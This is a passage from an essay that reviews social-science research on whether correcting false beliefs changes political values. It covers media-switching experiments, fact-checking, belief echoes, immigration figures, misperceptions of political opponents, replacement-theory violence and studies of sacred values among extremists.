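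The usual tool for such data is the *cross-lagged panel model*. Applied to two surveys about danger and order, it consists of two equations:

order₂ = a × order₁ + b × danger₁ + error

danger₂ = c × danger₁ + d × order₁ + error

The small numbers mark the first and second surveys. The coefficient b measures whether, among people who wanted order equally at first, those who saw more danger then wanted more order later. The coefficient d measures the effect in the other direction, from wanting order to seeing danger. A single survey can't separate the two directions, so using two surveys is an improvement, but the results can still mislead.

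Suppose that upbringing alone determines how dangerous people think the world is and how much order they want, and that neither affects the other. Suppose also that half the variation in each answer comes from upbringing and half is momentary noise. Every correlation between two answers is then .5. With all the answers on a common scale, the model still estimates both b and d at .33, because each noisy answer holds some information about upbringing that the other lacks. If three quarters of the variation in the danger answers is noise instead, b falls to about .20 and d to about .30. A researcher would wrongly conclude that wanting order makes people see danger.

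In this example, the more stable answer looks like the stronger cause. Political attitudes were more stable than morals in Hatemi and colleagues' data, so the same distortion could account for part of their result. Their finding still counts against the theory they tested, which implies that moral foundations should be more stable than political attitudes.

Onraet, Dhont and Van Hiel (2014), in *The relationships between internal and external threat and right-wing attitudes*, surveyed 800 people three times over 19 months and analysed the results with a cross-lagged model. People who saw more threats to society, such as economic trouble, were later more authoritarian and more in favour of group dominance. People who were more authoritarian also later saw more threats. Private worries predicted neither attitude, which makes it less likely that a generally anxious temperament explains the result.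 Earlier studies over five months and a year had also found that a sense of threat and authoritarianism predict each other.

In *The influence of social dominance orientation and right-wing authoritarianism on environmentalism*, Stanley, Milfont and colleagues (2019) followed a national sample for five years. People's willingness to change their habits for the environment predicted their later social dominance orientation, a general preference for hierarchy, more strongly than the reverse. This is surprising, because one would expect the general preference to shape the specific commitment. Perhaps acting on a specific commitment changes a person's broader outlook, or perhaps the result only reflects a difference in how noisy the two measures are.

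A newer version, the random-intercept model, compares each person with their own average. It tests whether people who see more danger than usual at one point want more order than usual later. In the upbringing example, it would correctly find no effect in either direction. But it needs at least three surveys, and it can still give a wrong result if something else, such as a new job in a rough district, changes both answers.

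The evidence favours influence in both directions between beliefs and values. For beliefs about particular facts, the evidence is stronger that values and politics shape beliefs, because Barron and colleagues tested this in an experiment on real political beliefs. Some evidence from scenarios and repeated surveys suggests that a sense of danger makes people more authoritarian, but the effects of real attacks on values look mostly short-lived. Adults can pick a news channel that suits their politics, but the balance may be different for people who don't choose what they hear, such as a six-year-old in a Nazi classroom, who had no politics.

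## What remains after a false belief is corrected

People choose their own news channels, so comparing the viewers of two channels reveals little about how either channel affects them. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla avoided this problem by paying regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN for a month. They report the results in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). Many of these viewers already held firm beliefs about the issues in the news, so the experiment is closer than most to a test of correction.

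### A month of CNN

Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN, and wrote to them offering paid surveys. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they then randomly chose some of the volunteers and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings from 31 August to 25 September 2020. Joe Biden was running against President Trump at the time. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 people were offered this and averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week, while the other 459 were not paid to switch. To collect the money, viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and they averaged 12.4 correct answers out of 15.

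According to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, 92 per cent of the volunteers called themselves Republicans, and they normally watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. The site also reports that CNN devoted 21,244 words that month to Trump's failure to protect people from Covid-19, compared with 2,086 on Fox. Fox concentrated on racial protests and, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, portrayed Democrats as allies of violent protesters.

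| Subject of the question | What it mainly measures | CNN group, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries controlled the pandemic better | Factual belief | 6 points more likely to agree |
| Biden would end police funding | Factual belief | 6 points less likely to agree |
| Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes | Factual belief | Less likely to agree |
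| Fox would report it if Trump did something bad | Factual belief about a source | Less likely to agree |
| Voting by post | Attitude to a policy | 7 points more supportive |
| Donald Trump | Attitude to a person | 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer |
| CNN | Attitude to a source | No more favourable |
| Race, policing and climate change | Attitudes | Largely unchanged |
| Choice of president | Behaviour | No effect |

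Hume would have predicted the results on postal voting. Viewers became less convinced that Democrats were using postal votes to cheat, and more willing to let people vote that way. They could change their minds without caring more about access to voting or less about honest elections.

The effects on attitudes were small. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that Trump's ratings fell by about 0.07 of a standard deviation. Views on issues in the news became more liberal by about 0.05 of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant.

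According to a heading in Lempinen's press release, the news changed viewers' opinions but not their values. The evidence that their values didn't change is that their attitudes to race, policing and climate change stayed much the same. But these attitudes are opinions too, and viewers had no reason to change them when they had learned nothing new about those subjects. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* reports that viewers learned about, and moderated their attitudes on, subjects that the channels covered. The CNN group did rank Covid-19 above the harm done by racial protests, but hearing about a pandemic for a month could make anyone think about it more, whatever their values.

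In late November, 727 of the participants answered another survey. Most of the paid viewers had gone back to Fox by then. *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes?* (News Literacy Matters, 2022) quotes Broockman and Kalla as saying that the effects had "largely receded". Kalla was more cautious in Yale Alumni Magazine, calling the later data inconclusive.

Fox may have taught its viewers the old beliefs again, but people also forget what they learn from the news, and the election had taken place in the meantime. A group of viewers kept away from both channels for those two months could separate forgetting from relearning, but Broockman and Kalla's experiment had no such group.

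The November survey could not show whether judgments outlast the beliefs behind them, because the beliefs had faded too. It does suggest how a harsh judgment could last for decades without any change in values. If a station repeats the crime claim every evening, the voter in the housing ballot may change their mind after reading the police records in spring, but return to their earlier view by summer.

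### Fact-checks that leave opinions alone

Fact-checking experiments test one claim at a time, so it is easier to see which belief has changed. In 2016, Trump told the Republican convention that violent crime was out of control. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues had people read a news article about the speech. Some versions included official statistics showing that the homicide rate had halved since 1991. In some of these, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, dismissed the statistics, and in one he also accused the FBI of political bias.

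The statistics made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, even among Trump's supporters and even when Manafort's reply came right after, but did not measurably change what people thought of Trump. A second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, corrected a claim about jobs in Michigan and Ohio and had the same result.

Nyhan and colleagues asked about a judgment that may never have depended on the crime claim, so this result need not show loyalty that facts can't change. A supporter who wants lower taxes and conservative judges still wants them after learning that Trump exaggerated about crime. It would be more useful to test whether people who had just learned that crime was falling still wanted tougher policing.

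Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments with 17,681 people in the last two months of the 2020 campaign. They used 21 false claims then in circulation and PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. Participants rated each claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Reading a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points, and reading the fact-check lowered it by 10.5, so people who saw both believed the claim less than people who saw neither. About two thirds of the fact-checks' effect remained a week later, and half remained after more than two weeks. Feelings about the politicians and groups in the claims moved by less than half a point out of 100.

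That effect was tiny partly because the beliefs themselves moved so little. If feelings change in proportion to beliefs, a correction that took someone from complete certainty to complete disbelief would move their feelings by less than 0.5 ÷ 10.5 × 100, or about 5 points. The proportion may well differ for people who are very sure of a claim, but on this estimate almost everything people felt about these politicians came from something other than the false claims. The claims had hardly changed anyone's feelings in the first place, so the fact-checks had very little to undo.

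Coppock and colleagues tested only a few false claims on each person, and they acknowledge that harm might build up over many. Someone who has absorbed a hundred stories about corrupt Democrats will not feel very differently after one of those stories is corrected.

### Belief echoes

*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative information about a politician continued to lower people's opinions of the politician after it was discredited, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls these lingering effects *belief echoes*. A single accusation can do more damage to someone the audience has never heard of than to someone it already knows.

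In *Belief Echoes* (2014), a dissertation, Thorson reports that belief echoes occur even when people fully believe the correction, and distinguishes two kinds. An *affective* echo arises, largely without the person noticing, because the accusation makes a stronger emotional impression than its withdrawal. A *cognitive* echo arises when the person accepts that the charge was false but consciously reasons that a politician who attracts such charges has probably done something else wrong. Affective echoes occurred across party lines, whereas cognitive echoes were more likely when the false charge suited the person's existing politics.

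Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed participants imitation social media posts about invented candidates. Each participant read about some candidates who faced no accusation, some who were accused of misconduct, and some who were accused and then cleared by a second post. Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those who had never been accused. The standardized effect was at first between 0.50 and 0.56, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. It fell to 0.27 within about half an hour, and in the second experiment it was still 0.27 two days later.

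Forgetting the refutation does not seem to explain the lingering effect. The effect on ratings remained when Cohen and colleagues counted only the candidates whose posts a participant later recognized correctly. But a person can remember a refutation without believing it. They cite earlier work in which the lingering effect was larger among people who said they did not believe the retraction. They also cite two sets of experiments about people outside politics in which a retraction removed the damage completely. In one set, some participants overcorrected.

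Cohen and colleagues had the same people rate accused and unaccused candidates. If reading the posts had changed how much participants cared about honesty in general, it should have affected their ratings of every candidate. The study found a difference between candidates, so the lower ratings fairly clearly reflect an attitude to the person accused rather than a change in values.

The housing voter could show either kind of echo after accepting the police records. The voter might still feel uneasy when a family from the group moves in next door, or might reason that the police wouldn't have had to look into the group if there were nothing to find. The second reaction is another factual belief, and a poorly reasoned one. In the correction test's scoring, the unease is the extra term for dislike and the new suspicion raises H, but neither changes w.

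Before looking for lingering effects of a false belief, a researcher has to check that the correction worked. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association concludes from several meta-analyses that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, however, cites research suggesting that debunking may be 60 per cent less effective against real misinformation than against examples invented for an experiment. It also cites a meta-analysis of science-related misinformation that found no significant effect of corrections.

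The two reviews also differ on whether detail helps. The first recommends explaining in detail why a claim is wrong, but the second reports that misinformation persisted more when the debunking was more detailed. This may be because researchers write more detailed debunkings for claims that are harder to dislodge.

*Debunking health myths on the internet* suggests that some false beliefs survive because people use them to explain other things. A correction that removes the explanation without supplying a new one leaves an uncomfortable gap. The housing voter may have blamed the group for closed shops and a declining high street. The records don't show why the shops closed, so the voter has a reason to keep believing some version of the claim.

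### Correcting the number of immigrants

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. In a study by Jack Citrin and John Sides, which Sides describes in Good Authority, the public's estimate was 28 per cent of the population when the true figure was 12. People who give higher estimates also tend to view immigration less favourably. If the overestimate causes the hostility, telling people the true figure should reduce it.

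In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) tested this in four national surveys. Some respondents guessed the figure, some guessed and then learned the answer, some read the answer without guessing, and others did neither. All then said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer).

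The results were inconsistent. In 2006, people whom the survey corrected wanted slightly more restriction than people who had only guessed (3.74 against 3.51). In 2008, people who read the answer wanted slightly less than those who had only guessed (3.53 against 3.83). Two surveys in 2010 were meant to resolve this. In one, reading the answer raised support for restriction by 0.23 points, and in the other it made almost no difference. The average effect was 0.10 points, which is not statistically significant. People who had overestimated the most responded no more than anyone else, and learning the true share of immigrants in one's own postal district made no clear difference. The published version, by Hopkins and colleagues (2019), extends the work to seven experiments over 11 years.

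One explanation, which Hopkins and colleagues favour, is that people who already dislike immigration give a high figure because it fits how they feel.

Another explanation is that the size of a group isn't much of a reason for or against anything. Someone who thinks immigrants take jobs, and hears that there are half as many immigrants as they thought, may only conclude that each one is a bigger problem. A figure about jobs, crime or welfare should matter more, because it concerns the harm people fear.

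The results of such corrections are mixed. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about how much welfare Mexican immigrants use, and attitudes to immigration again changed little. The researchers attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts". If people who lose one argument switch to another, as Ringel and colleagues would expect, their attitude did not depend on the argument about welfare.

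Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva, in *Immigration and Redistribution* (2023), surveyed people in six countries and found that they overestimated the number of immigrants and underestimated how educated and employed they were. Telling people the true number and origins of immigrants did not make them more willing to support redistribution. If anything, it reminded them of immigration, which by itself reduced their support. A story about one hard-working immigrant was somewhat more effective than the statistics.

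Grigorieff et al., in *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants?*, got a more encouraging result. They gave half of their American participants five statistics about immigrants, including their numbers, unemployment and imprisonment. These participants viewed immigrants more favourably, and the effect was still there four weeks later. Their views on immigration policy changed much less, except that Republicans became more willing to increase legal immigration.

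This suggests that at least part of the hostility toward immigrants in the United States rests on false beliefs about what they are like. The unchanged policy views are harder to interpret, because someone can think well of the immigrants already in the country and still believe that more would strain the schools. None of the five statistics was about schools.

A similar problem arises with beliefs about electoral fraud. Carey et al. (2024) point out that a specific false claim often expresses a more general distrust, which may remain after people stop believing the claim. They found that correcting individual claims about fraud did not change broader beliefs about whether elections were honest. But *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports large and lasting gains, so general distrust can be corrected.

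### Mistaken beliefs about political opponents

Some of the most promising corrections concern people's beliefs about their political opponents. Braley and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, found that the more American Democrats and Republicans thought the other party would break democratic rules, the more willing they were to break them too. When participants were shown that their opponents were more committed to the rules than they had thought, they became more committed themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

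A made-up example shows how somebody could break the rules of a system they value. Let a voter score obeying the rules at 10 if the other side obeys them too, and at −10 if the other side cheats and takes power for good. Breaking the rules scores 0 in either case. If p is the probability that the other side will cheat, then:

value of obeying = 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

For a voter who puts p at 0.7, obeying the rules is worth −4, so the voter breaks them. If the same voter learns that opponents are more honest and lowers p to 0.2, obeying is worth +6. The correction changes only the voter's belief about the other side. The voter's scores for each outcome, which stand for what the voter values, stay the same.

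Many people are wrong about how much the other party's supporters value democracy. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues surveyed 2,200 Americans in two studies for *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (2022), and found that supporters of both parties valued things like free and fair elections. But Democrats thought the average Democrat valued them 56 to 77 per cent more than the average Republican did, and Republicans thought the average Republican valued them 82 to 88 per cent more than the average Democrat did.

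In *Why partisans feel hated*, most people overestimated how much the other side disliked them, but they were right that the dislike was strong. In the first survey, Democrats rated Republicans at about 19 on a feeling thermometer, and Republicans rated Democrats at about 18.

Mernyk and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, tried the same approach with violence. Supporters of both parties greatly overestimated the other side's support for political violence. A brief correction reduced people's own support for it, and the reduction was still detectable about a month later, which is longer than most of the fact-checking experiments lasted. The attitude that changed was also a moral judgment about whether it is right to hurt people.

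Other researchers have found similar results. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) compared 25 treatments among about 32,000 Americans. Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents' views was one of the two strategies that most reduced support for undemocratic practices. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research among Jews and Arabs in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Most of them opposed violence between the groups but thought the other side opposed it much less. Learning that the other side strongly opposed violence made Jewish and Arab citizens oppose it more.

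According to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, Americans in one survey guessed that 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when 2.2 per cent did, and that 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when 6 per cent were. Correcting these beliefs about who belongs to each party reduced hostility to the other party.

These corrections probably work better than the immigration figures because they remove the reason for the judgment. Someone who would break the rules only in self-defence has no reason to do so once they stop believing there is a threat, whereas few people oppose immigration only because they think the figure is 28 rather than 12.

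There are other explanations. People who have just read that the other side rejects violence may say in a survey that they reject it too, because they feel they ought to look equally decent. A follow-up a month later makes this less likely, since the correction is no longer fresh, but doesn't rule it out. The correction also shows participants what other people approve of, so some may simply be following a norm. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found that Americans across the political spectrum overwhelmingly endorse democratic norms and reject political violence, so even a large proportional fall in support for violence may involve few people.

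As in the housing ballot, a judgment can return to normal even if the value behind it has weakened. If years of suspicion had halved what the voter gains from democracy working as it should, from 10 to 5, then with p at 0.2, obeying would still be worth 5 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = +2. Braley and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because nobody measured the same people's commitment before the parties came to distrust each other.

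### Old beliefs and brief corrections

Broockman and Kalla's viewers had typically watched 14 hours of Fox a week. The group paid to watch CNN then watched about 23 hours of it, less than two weeks' worth of their usual viewing. Someone who had watched Fox at that rate for ten years would have seen more than 7,000 hours. If some of the viewers' attitudes to race and policing no longer depended on any particular fact, one month was too short to show it, because too few of their factual beliefs changed.

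Cohen and colleagues had the opposite problem. They could correct a false belief completely because they had created it moments earlier, but this left participants no time to act on it, build friendships around it or pass it on to their children. Most of the ways a false belief could turn into a new value take years.

A few experiments run for longer, such as the study by Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) of seven months of exposure to media from the other political side in Türkiye. But no researcher could ethically plant a false belief and leave it in place for a decade. Coppock and colleagues considered it unethical to leave participants misinformed even until the next survey, so at the end of the first session they showed the fact-checks to the people who had read the false claims. As a result, they could not measure how long an uncorrected false claim lasts.

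The missing evidence would have to come from people who believed something false for years, for reasons no researcher controlled, and then gave it up for good. None of these experiments followed anyone through that whole process.

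## Violent extremism and values that are not for trade

Few people give up a false belief after holding it for years, but some former members of violent movements have. Many former members thought it right to kill strangers while they belonged. This may not have been a change of values, though it looks like a very clear one. Most people accept killing in defence of their family or country, and an extremist may accept no more than that but be wrong about who is attacking whom.

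### The replacement theory

According to Klofstad, Christley and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in White Replacement*, people who believe in "white replacement" think that powerful politicians and business leaders are secretly replacing white populations with non-white immigrants, who work for lower wages and have more children. Many versions add that the plotters are Jewish. The theory combines three factual claims:

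- The white share of the population in Western countries is falling.
- Powerful people are causing this on purpose.
- If they succeed, white people will disappear.

The white share of the population is falling in the United States and much of western Europe, but nobody is orchestrating the change, and a group's share can shrink without the group disappearing.

Someone who believes all three claims, and also thinks voting is useless because the plotters run the government, needs only one moral principle to justify violence. The principle is that people may use force to save their group from destruction when nothing else will work. Many peaceful people accept it when they think of the Jews who fought the Nazis in the Warsaw ghetto.

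The man who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 seems to have reasoned this way. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* reports that he first heard of the theory on white supremacist talk radio in 2016 or 2017 and doubted that the problem was as big as the presenters claimed. He then followed the news more closely, including mainstream channels such as CNN, and by April 2018 he was convinced. He came to see himself as a soldier in a war he believed Jews were waging on white people. His belief in the threat clearly came before the violence, though a regular listener to such a station may already have disliked Jews.

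This defensive argument doesn't explain the choice of victims. In 2022 another believer killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Most Black Americans come from families that have lived in the country for many generations, so a false belief about immigration gives no reason to attack them. *Anti-Black Political Violence and the Historical Legacy of the Great Replacement Conspiracy* argues that white Americans' support for violence against Black people goes back to slavery, long before the theory existed. To attack those shoppers because of the theory, the killer also needed either further false beliefs about them or very little concern for their lives.

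The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 also wrote that he was protecting white people and their children. But *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* quotes a passage in which he says that the only Muslims he truly hates are converts from his own people, whom he calls traitors to their race. A white person who converts to Islam doesn't reduce the number of white people. His hatred of converts seems to come from a demand for loyalty to race and heritage, and no population figures could refute that. (Killers write manifestos to win followers, so they may present their motives as more defensive than they are.)

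The theory's factual claims can also spread without racist values. In a national survey of 2,001 Americans in 2022, Klofstad and colleagues found that 32 per cent agreed that powerful people were trying to replace white Americans with cheaper foreign labourers. Among the 1,560 white respondents the figure was 33 per cent, so roughly 28 per cent of the others agreed too. Presumably few of those others wanted white people to rule. *Predictors and prevalence of support for white nationalism in the United States* found a correlation of only .31 between supporting white nationalism and believing in replacement. Even that may overstate the link between the belief and the value, because the study's description of white nationalism included the idea that white people are under threat.

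Polls on the theory don't all measure the same belief. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* counted people as believers if they agreed that immigrants are replacing native-born white people in America. This statement doesn't mention a plot, so someone could agree with it based on census data.

### Whether the belief leads to violence

If a third of American adults believe some version of the theory, that is more than 80 million people, and only a handful have killed for it. The belief may still make violence more likely. *The great replacement conspiracy* (Obaidi et al., 2022) used two surveys and an experiment in Denmark and Norway to link the belief to violent intentions and support for persecuting Muslims. A sense that Muslims threatened the country's culture partly explained the link.

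*Living Under Threat*, an earlier paper by Obaidi, Kunst and colleagues, compared different kinds of perceived threat. Norwegians who felt that their culture was under threat were more likely to say they would join an anti-Islamic movement, but fear of terrorism or of losing resources and safety did not independently predict this. Among Americans, perceived threats to culture and to resources or safety both predicted willingness to persecute Muslims, and fear of terrorism again did not. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to reduce hostility with accurate figures on terrorism. Whether a culture is under threat depends partly on facts about what newcomers believe, but also on which parts of the culture a person wants to keep.

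Obaidi, Bergh and Dovidio (2025), in *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, tested whether two groups grow more hostile as they hear about each other's hostility. In 2018, 349 non-Muslim Danes read either a neutral text about wearing glasses while driving or a text about Muslims in Scandinavia endorsing violence against the West. The text about Muslims exaggerated real findings, in the style of Denmark's right-wing media. Next, 245 Danish Muslims read either a neutral text or a report that non-Muslims had reacted with hostility. Months later, the researchers told each group that the other had become even more hostile. Each time, participants rated their agreement with statements such as one about being prepared to use violence to defend their own group if nothing else helped.

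Among non-Muslims, the threatening text raised violent intentions in the first round (B = 0.26). In Obaidi and colleagues' model, this means that scores were about 30 per cent further above the bottom of the scale among people who did not reject violence altogether. The effect was larger in the second round. Among Muslims, the first report had no reliable effect (B = 0.10). The gap between the two Muslim groups widened later, partly because the comparison group became less inclined to violence. In both samples, 56 per cent of people dropped out between rounds. Average scores were low, at 2.27 for non-Muslims and 2.44 for Muslims on a seven-point scale.

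Before the second round, non-Muslims read that many Muslims had reacted with even more hostility and more support for jihadist violence. The first-round results do not support that statement. Obaidi and colleagues say they gave participants no bogus information, but this message seems to have been at least an exaggeration. That makes the experiment more relevant to false beliefs, since non-Muslims' violent intentions rose after they read the message. The researchers corrected participants' misconceptions during debriefing. Asking about violence again afterward would have tested whether the correction changed those intentions.

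People can react like this without changing their values. *Understanding Violent Radicalization and Conspiracy Belief in Dutch Youth Aged 16–25* describes an experiment in which people who imagined living in a society full of conspiracies reported stronger violent intentions than people who imagined one with few. A few minutes of imagination is unlikely to have changed their values. They had probably worked out what their existing values would allow if powerful people were plotting against them.

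People already inclined to violence may be drawn to the theory. In Klofstad and colleagues' survey data, believers were more likely to say they were ready for political violence and that they had committed some in the past year. They also scored higher on a wish for chaos and on antisocial traits such as psychopathy. Attitudes to minorities, immigrants and women accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the variation in belief that the model could explain, and media habits for only about 4 per cent. The small share for media habits is surprising, because Tucker Carlson promoted the theory more than 400 times on his Fox News programme. Klofstad and colleagues think such broadcasts mostly remind people of a theory they already believe or are disposed to believe. If so, many violent believers had harsh values before they came to believe the theory.

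Evidence also suggests that people who feel their group's existence is at stake want more than protection. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* studied young Israeli Jews and concluded that their support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with whether violence would improve their situation. This resembles resentment as Hume described it. Telling such a person that violence doesn't work would not address their main reason for supporting it, but showing that the supposed enemy had done nothing wrong might.

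### Sacred values

Psychologists call a value *sacred* if its holder refuses to trade it for money or other material gains. The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and their colleagues have studied such values in several conflicts. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes one of their methods. Researchers offer religious people real money to write "I don't believe in God" on paper, which they can then burn. Some people refuse even though nobody else will ever know what they wrote.

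Sacred values needn't be extreme or rest on a false belief, and Atran lists the presumption of innocence among them. In a 2025 survey of 613 Taiwanese reservists, emergency workers and others likely to respond to an invasion, 49 per cent both regarded democracy as sacred and were "fused" with Taiwan. *Fusion* means feeling inseparable from a group, and researchers measure it by asking people to place a small circle for themselves in relation to a larger one for the group. Atran calls people with both traits *devoted actors*, and in his surveys they are the most willing to make sacrifices.

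In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers in the occupied territories, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Nearly everyone disliked the deals, but only some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, said that no benefit to their people could ever justify the concession. Among the settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about giving up any of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 per cent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. About four fifths of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

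Each participant read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic version required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem in return for a state. In the second version, Israel would also pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the third, Israel would instead formally give up what it regards as its sacred right to the West Bank.

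The extra benefit reduced anger and support for violence among students and settlers who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. The symbolic concession, by contrast, cut the odds of intense anger among absolutist students roughly in half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to about a quarter. People who heard about the concession were no more confident that the deal would bring peace, so they don't seem to have reacted this way because they expected it to work better.

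In one of the settler experiments, the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism, and it too made absolutist settlers angrier. A belief could explain the anger at money, since a Palestinian whose enemy offers to pay for Jerusalem may conclude that the enemy thinks Palestinians can be bought, and feel insulted. That explanation fits the settler experiment less well, because a promise of peace is hardly a bribe.

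Ginges and colleagues randomly assigned the deals but could not randomly assign the values, so their results show that absolutists respond differently to offers, but not how they became absolutists. The results also show that even sacred values have limits, since absolutists who would not exchange land for money became less hostile when the other side made a symbolic concession by giving up something sacred of its own.

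### Exclusion, peers and the brain

*Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether social exclusion makes values sacred. The researchers surveyed 535 young Moroccan men in and around Barcelona. About half were willing to take part in or support violence for values that jihadist groups promote, and 38 of these agreed to have their brains scanned. Before the scan, each man played an online ball game with three simulated players who had Spanish names and faces. Half the men got a third of the throws, and the other half got only two of the 30.

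Afterwards, the excluded men were more willing to fight and die for values they had not held sacred, which for some included a ban on caricatures of Muhammad. Their willingness to fight for sacred values started higher and hardly changed. Pretus and colleagues call this a partial "sacralization" of ordinary values. But when they again asked 27 of the men whether they would trade those values for material benefits, the excluded men held an average of 1.54 of the six sacred and the others 1.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A two-minute game seems to have made the men angrier and more willing to fight without detectably changing which values they would trade.

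A separate study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (Hamid, Pretus and colleagues, 2019), scanned 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The men rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others, and gave the sacred ratings faster. Brain regions that earlier research had linked to weighing costs and benefits were less active during the sacred ratings. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that the men were following a rule rather than calculating.

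The scans are weaker evidence than the behaviour, partly because the two studies disagree. The inferior frontal gyrus was among the regions that were less active for sacred values in the Pakistani men, but its left side was more active for sacred values in the Moroccan men. Hamid and colleagues point out that some earlier studies only had people look at statements of values, while theirs asked for ratings. This can't explain the disagreement with Pretus and colleagues, who also asked for ratings.

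The researchers then showed the men in the Pakistani study an invented average, which the men believed was the average answer of Barcelona's Pakistani community. When this average was two points lower than a man's own rating, he became less willing to fight and die, and the drop was about the same for sacred and ordinary values. The men reported more outrage at the community's answer when the value was sacred. When the researchers reached 18 of the men six months later, nearly all the values that had been sacred still were.

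A false belief about their neighbours' opinions had therefore made supporters of a terrorist group less willing to use violence. In the terms used for the housing ballot, the perceived norm had changed. The men could be just as devoted to a cause while thinking that fewer people around them would approve of dying for it. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because in the follow-up researchers asked whether the values were sacred but didn't ask about fighting.

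### Facts that meet a sacred value

Refusing to trade a value for money is different from refusing evidence. A mother who wouldn't sell her child at any price will still stop suspecting a teacher of harming the child if she learns that the teacher was abroad at the time. But a sacred value should make corrections less effective in several ways, depending on what the person holds sacred.

Suppose the voter in the housing ballot holds the children's safety sacred and won't give up any of it for fairness. After accepting that the plan would prevent only 1 unit of harm instead of 8, this voter still votes yes, because preventing any harm is enough. The vote would change only if the voter came to believe that the plan would prevent no harm. Similarly, someone who holds the survival of white people sacred may accept that replacement is very unlikely and still regard a small chance as too great.

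If the voter holds separation itself sacred, even a crime figure of zero makes no difference, because the voter no longer supports the plan as a way to prevent anything. The factual claim can also become a test of loyalty, so that doubting the crime figures feels like siding with the enemy. The voter may then refuse to look at the records, and the correction has no chance to affect their values. Moralization could be a first step towards any of these outcomes. A person who has already hurt someone for the cause has a further reason to defend it.

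None of the experiments on sacred values tested this directly. Ginges and colleagues offered money, peace and symbolic concessions, and Hamid and colleagues told participants about other people's opinions. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* is related, but its finding concerns sharing news rather than believing it. It found that people are especially inclined to share news that suits their side when they hold extreme or moralized views, which suggests that they will rarely pass on a correction.

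A direct test would need people who believe the same false claim, only some of whom hold the related value sacred. Researchers would correct the claim, then compare people from the two groups whose beliefs had changed equally. If sacredness protects judgments from facts, those who hold the value sacred should change their judgments less. If it only makes people reject the evidence, both groups should change their judgments by the same amount.

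### Joining before believing

The Pittsburgh killer acted alone, on beliefs he already held. People who join extremist groups often join before they share the group's beliefs. The sociologist Kathleen Blee interviewed 34 women in American racist groups for *Inside Organized Racism* (2002) and found that many had done so. Some got to know a member socially, then learned from the group what its members believed about Jews and Black people. Most of the Rwandan killers similarly joined after someone approached them in person.

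The false beliefs cannot have first attracted these women, though they may have helped to keep them involved. Blee relied on people's memories of their own lives, and they may misremember how they joined. But a committed racist has little reason to claim she adopted her beliefs later than she did. If anything, we would expect her to date them too early.

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate opinion from action in their two-pyramids model. One pyramid sorts people by opinion. At the bottom are those who don't care about the cause, followed by those who sympathize with it, those who think it justifies violence, and, at the top, those who feel personally obliged to use violence. The other pyramid sorts people by what they do, from nothing at the bottom to legal activism, illegal acts, and finally terrorism. Someone can be high on one pyramid and low on the other, and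 people can skip levels.

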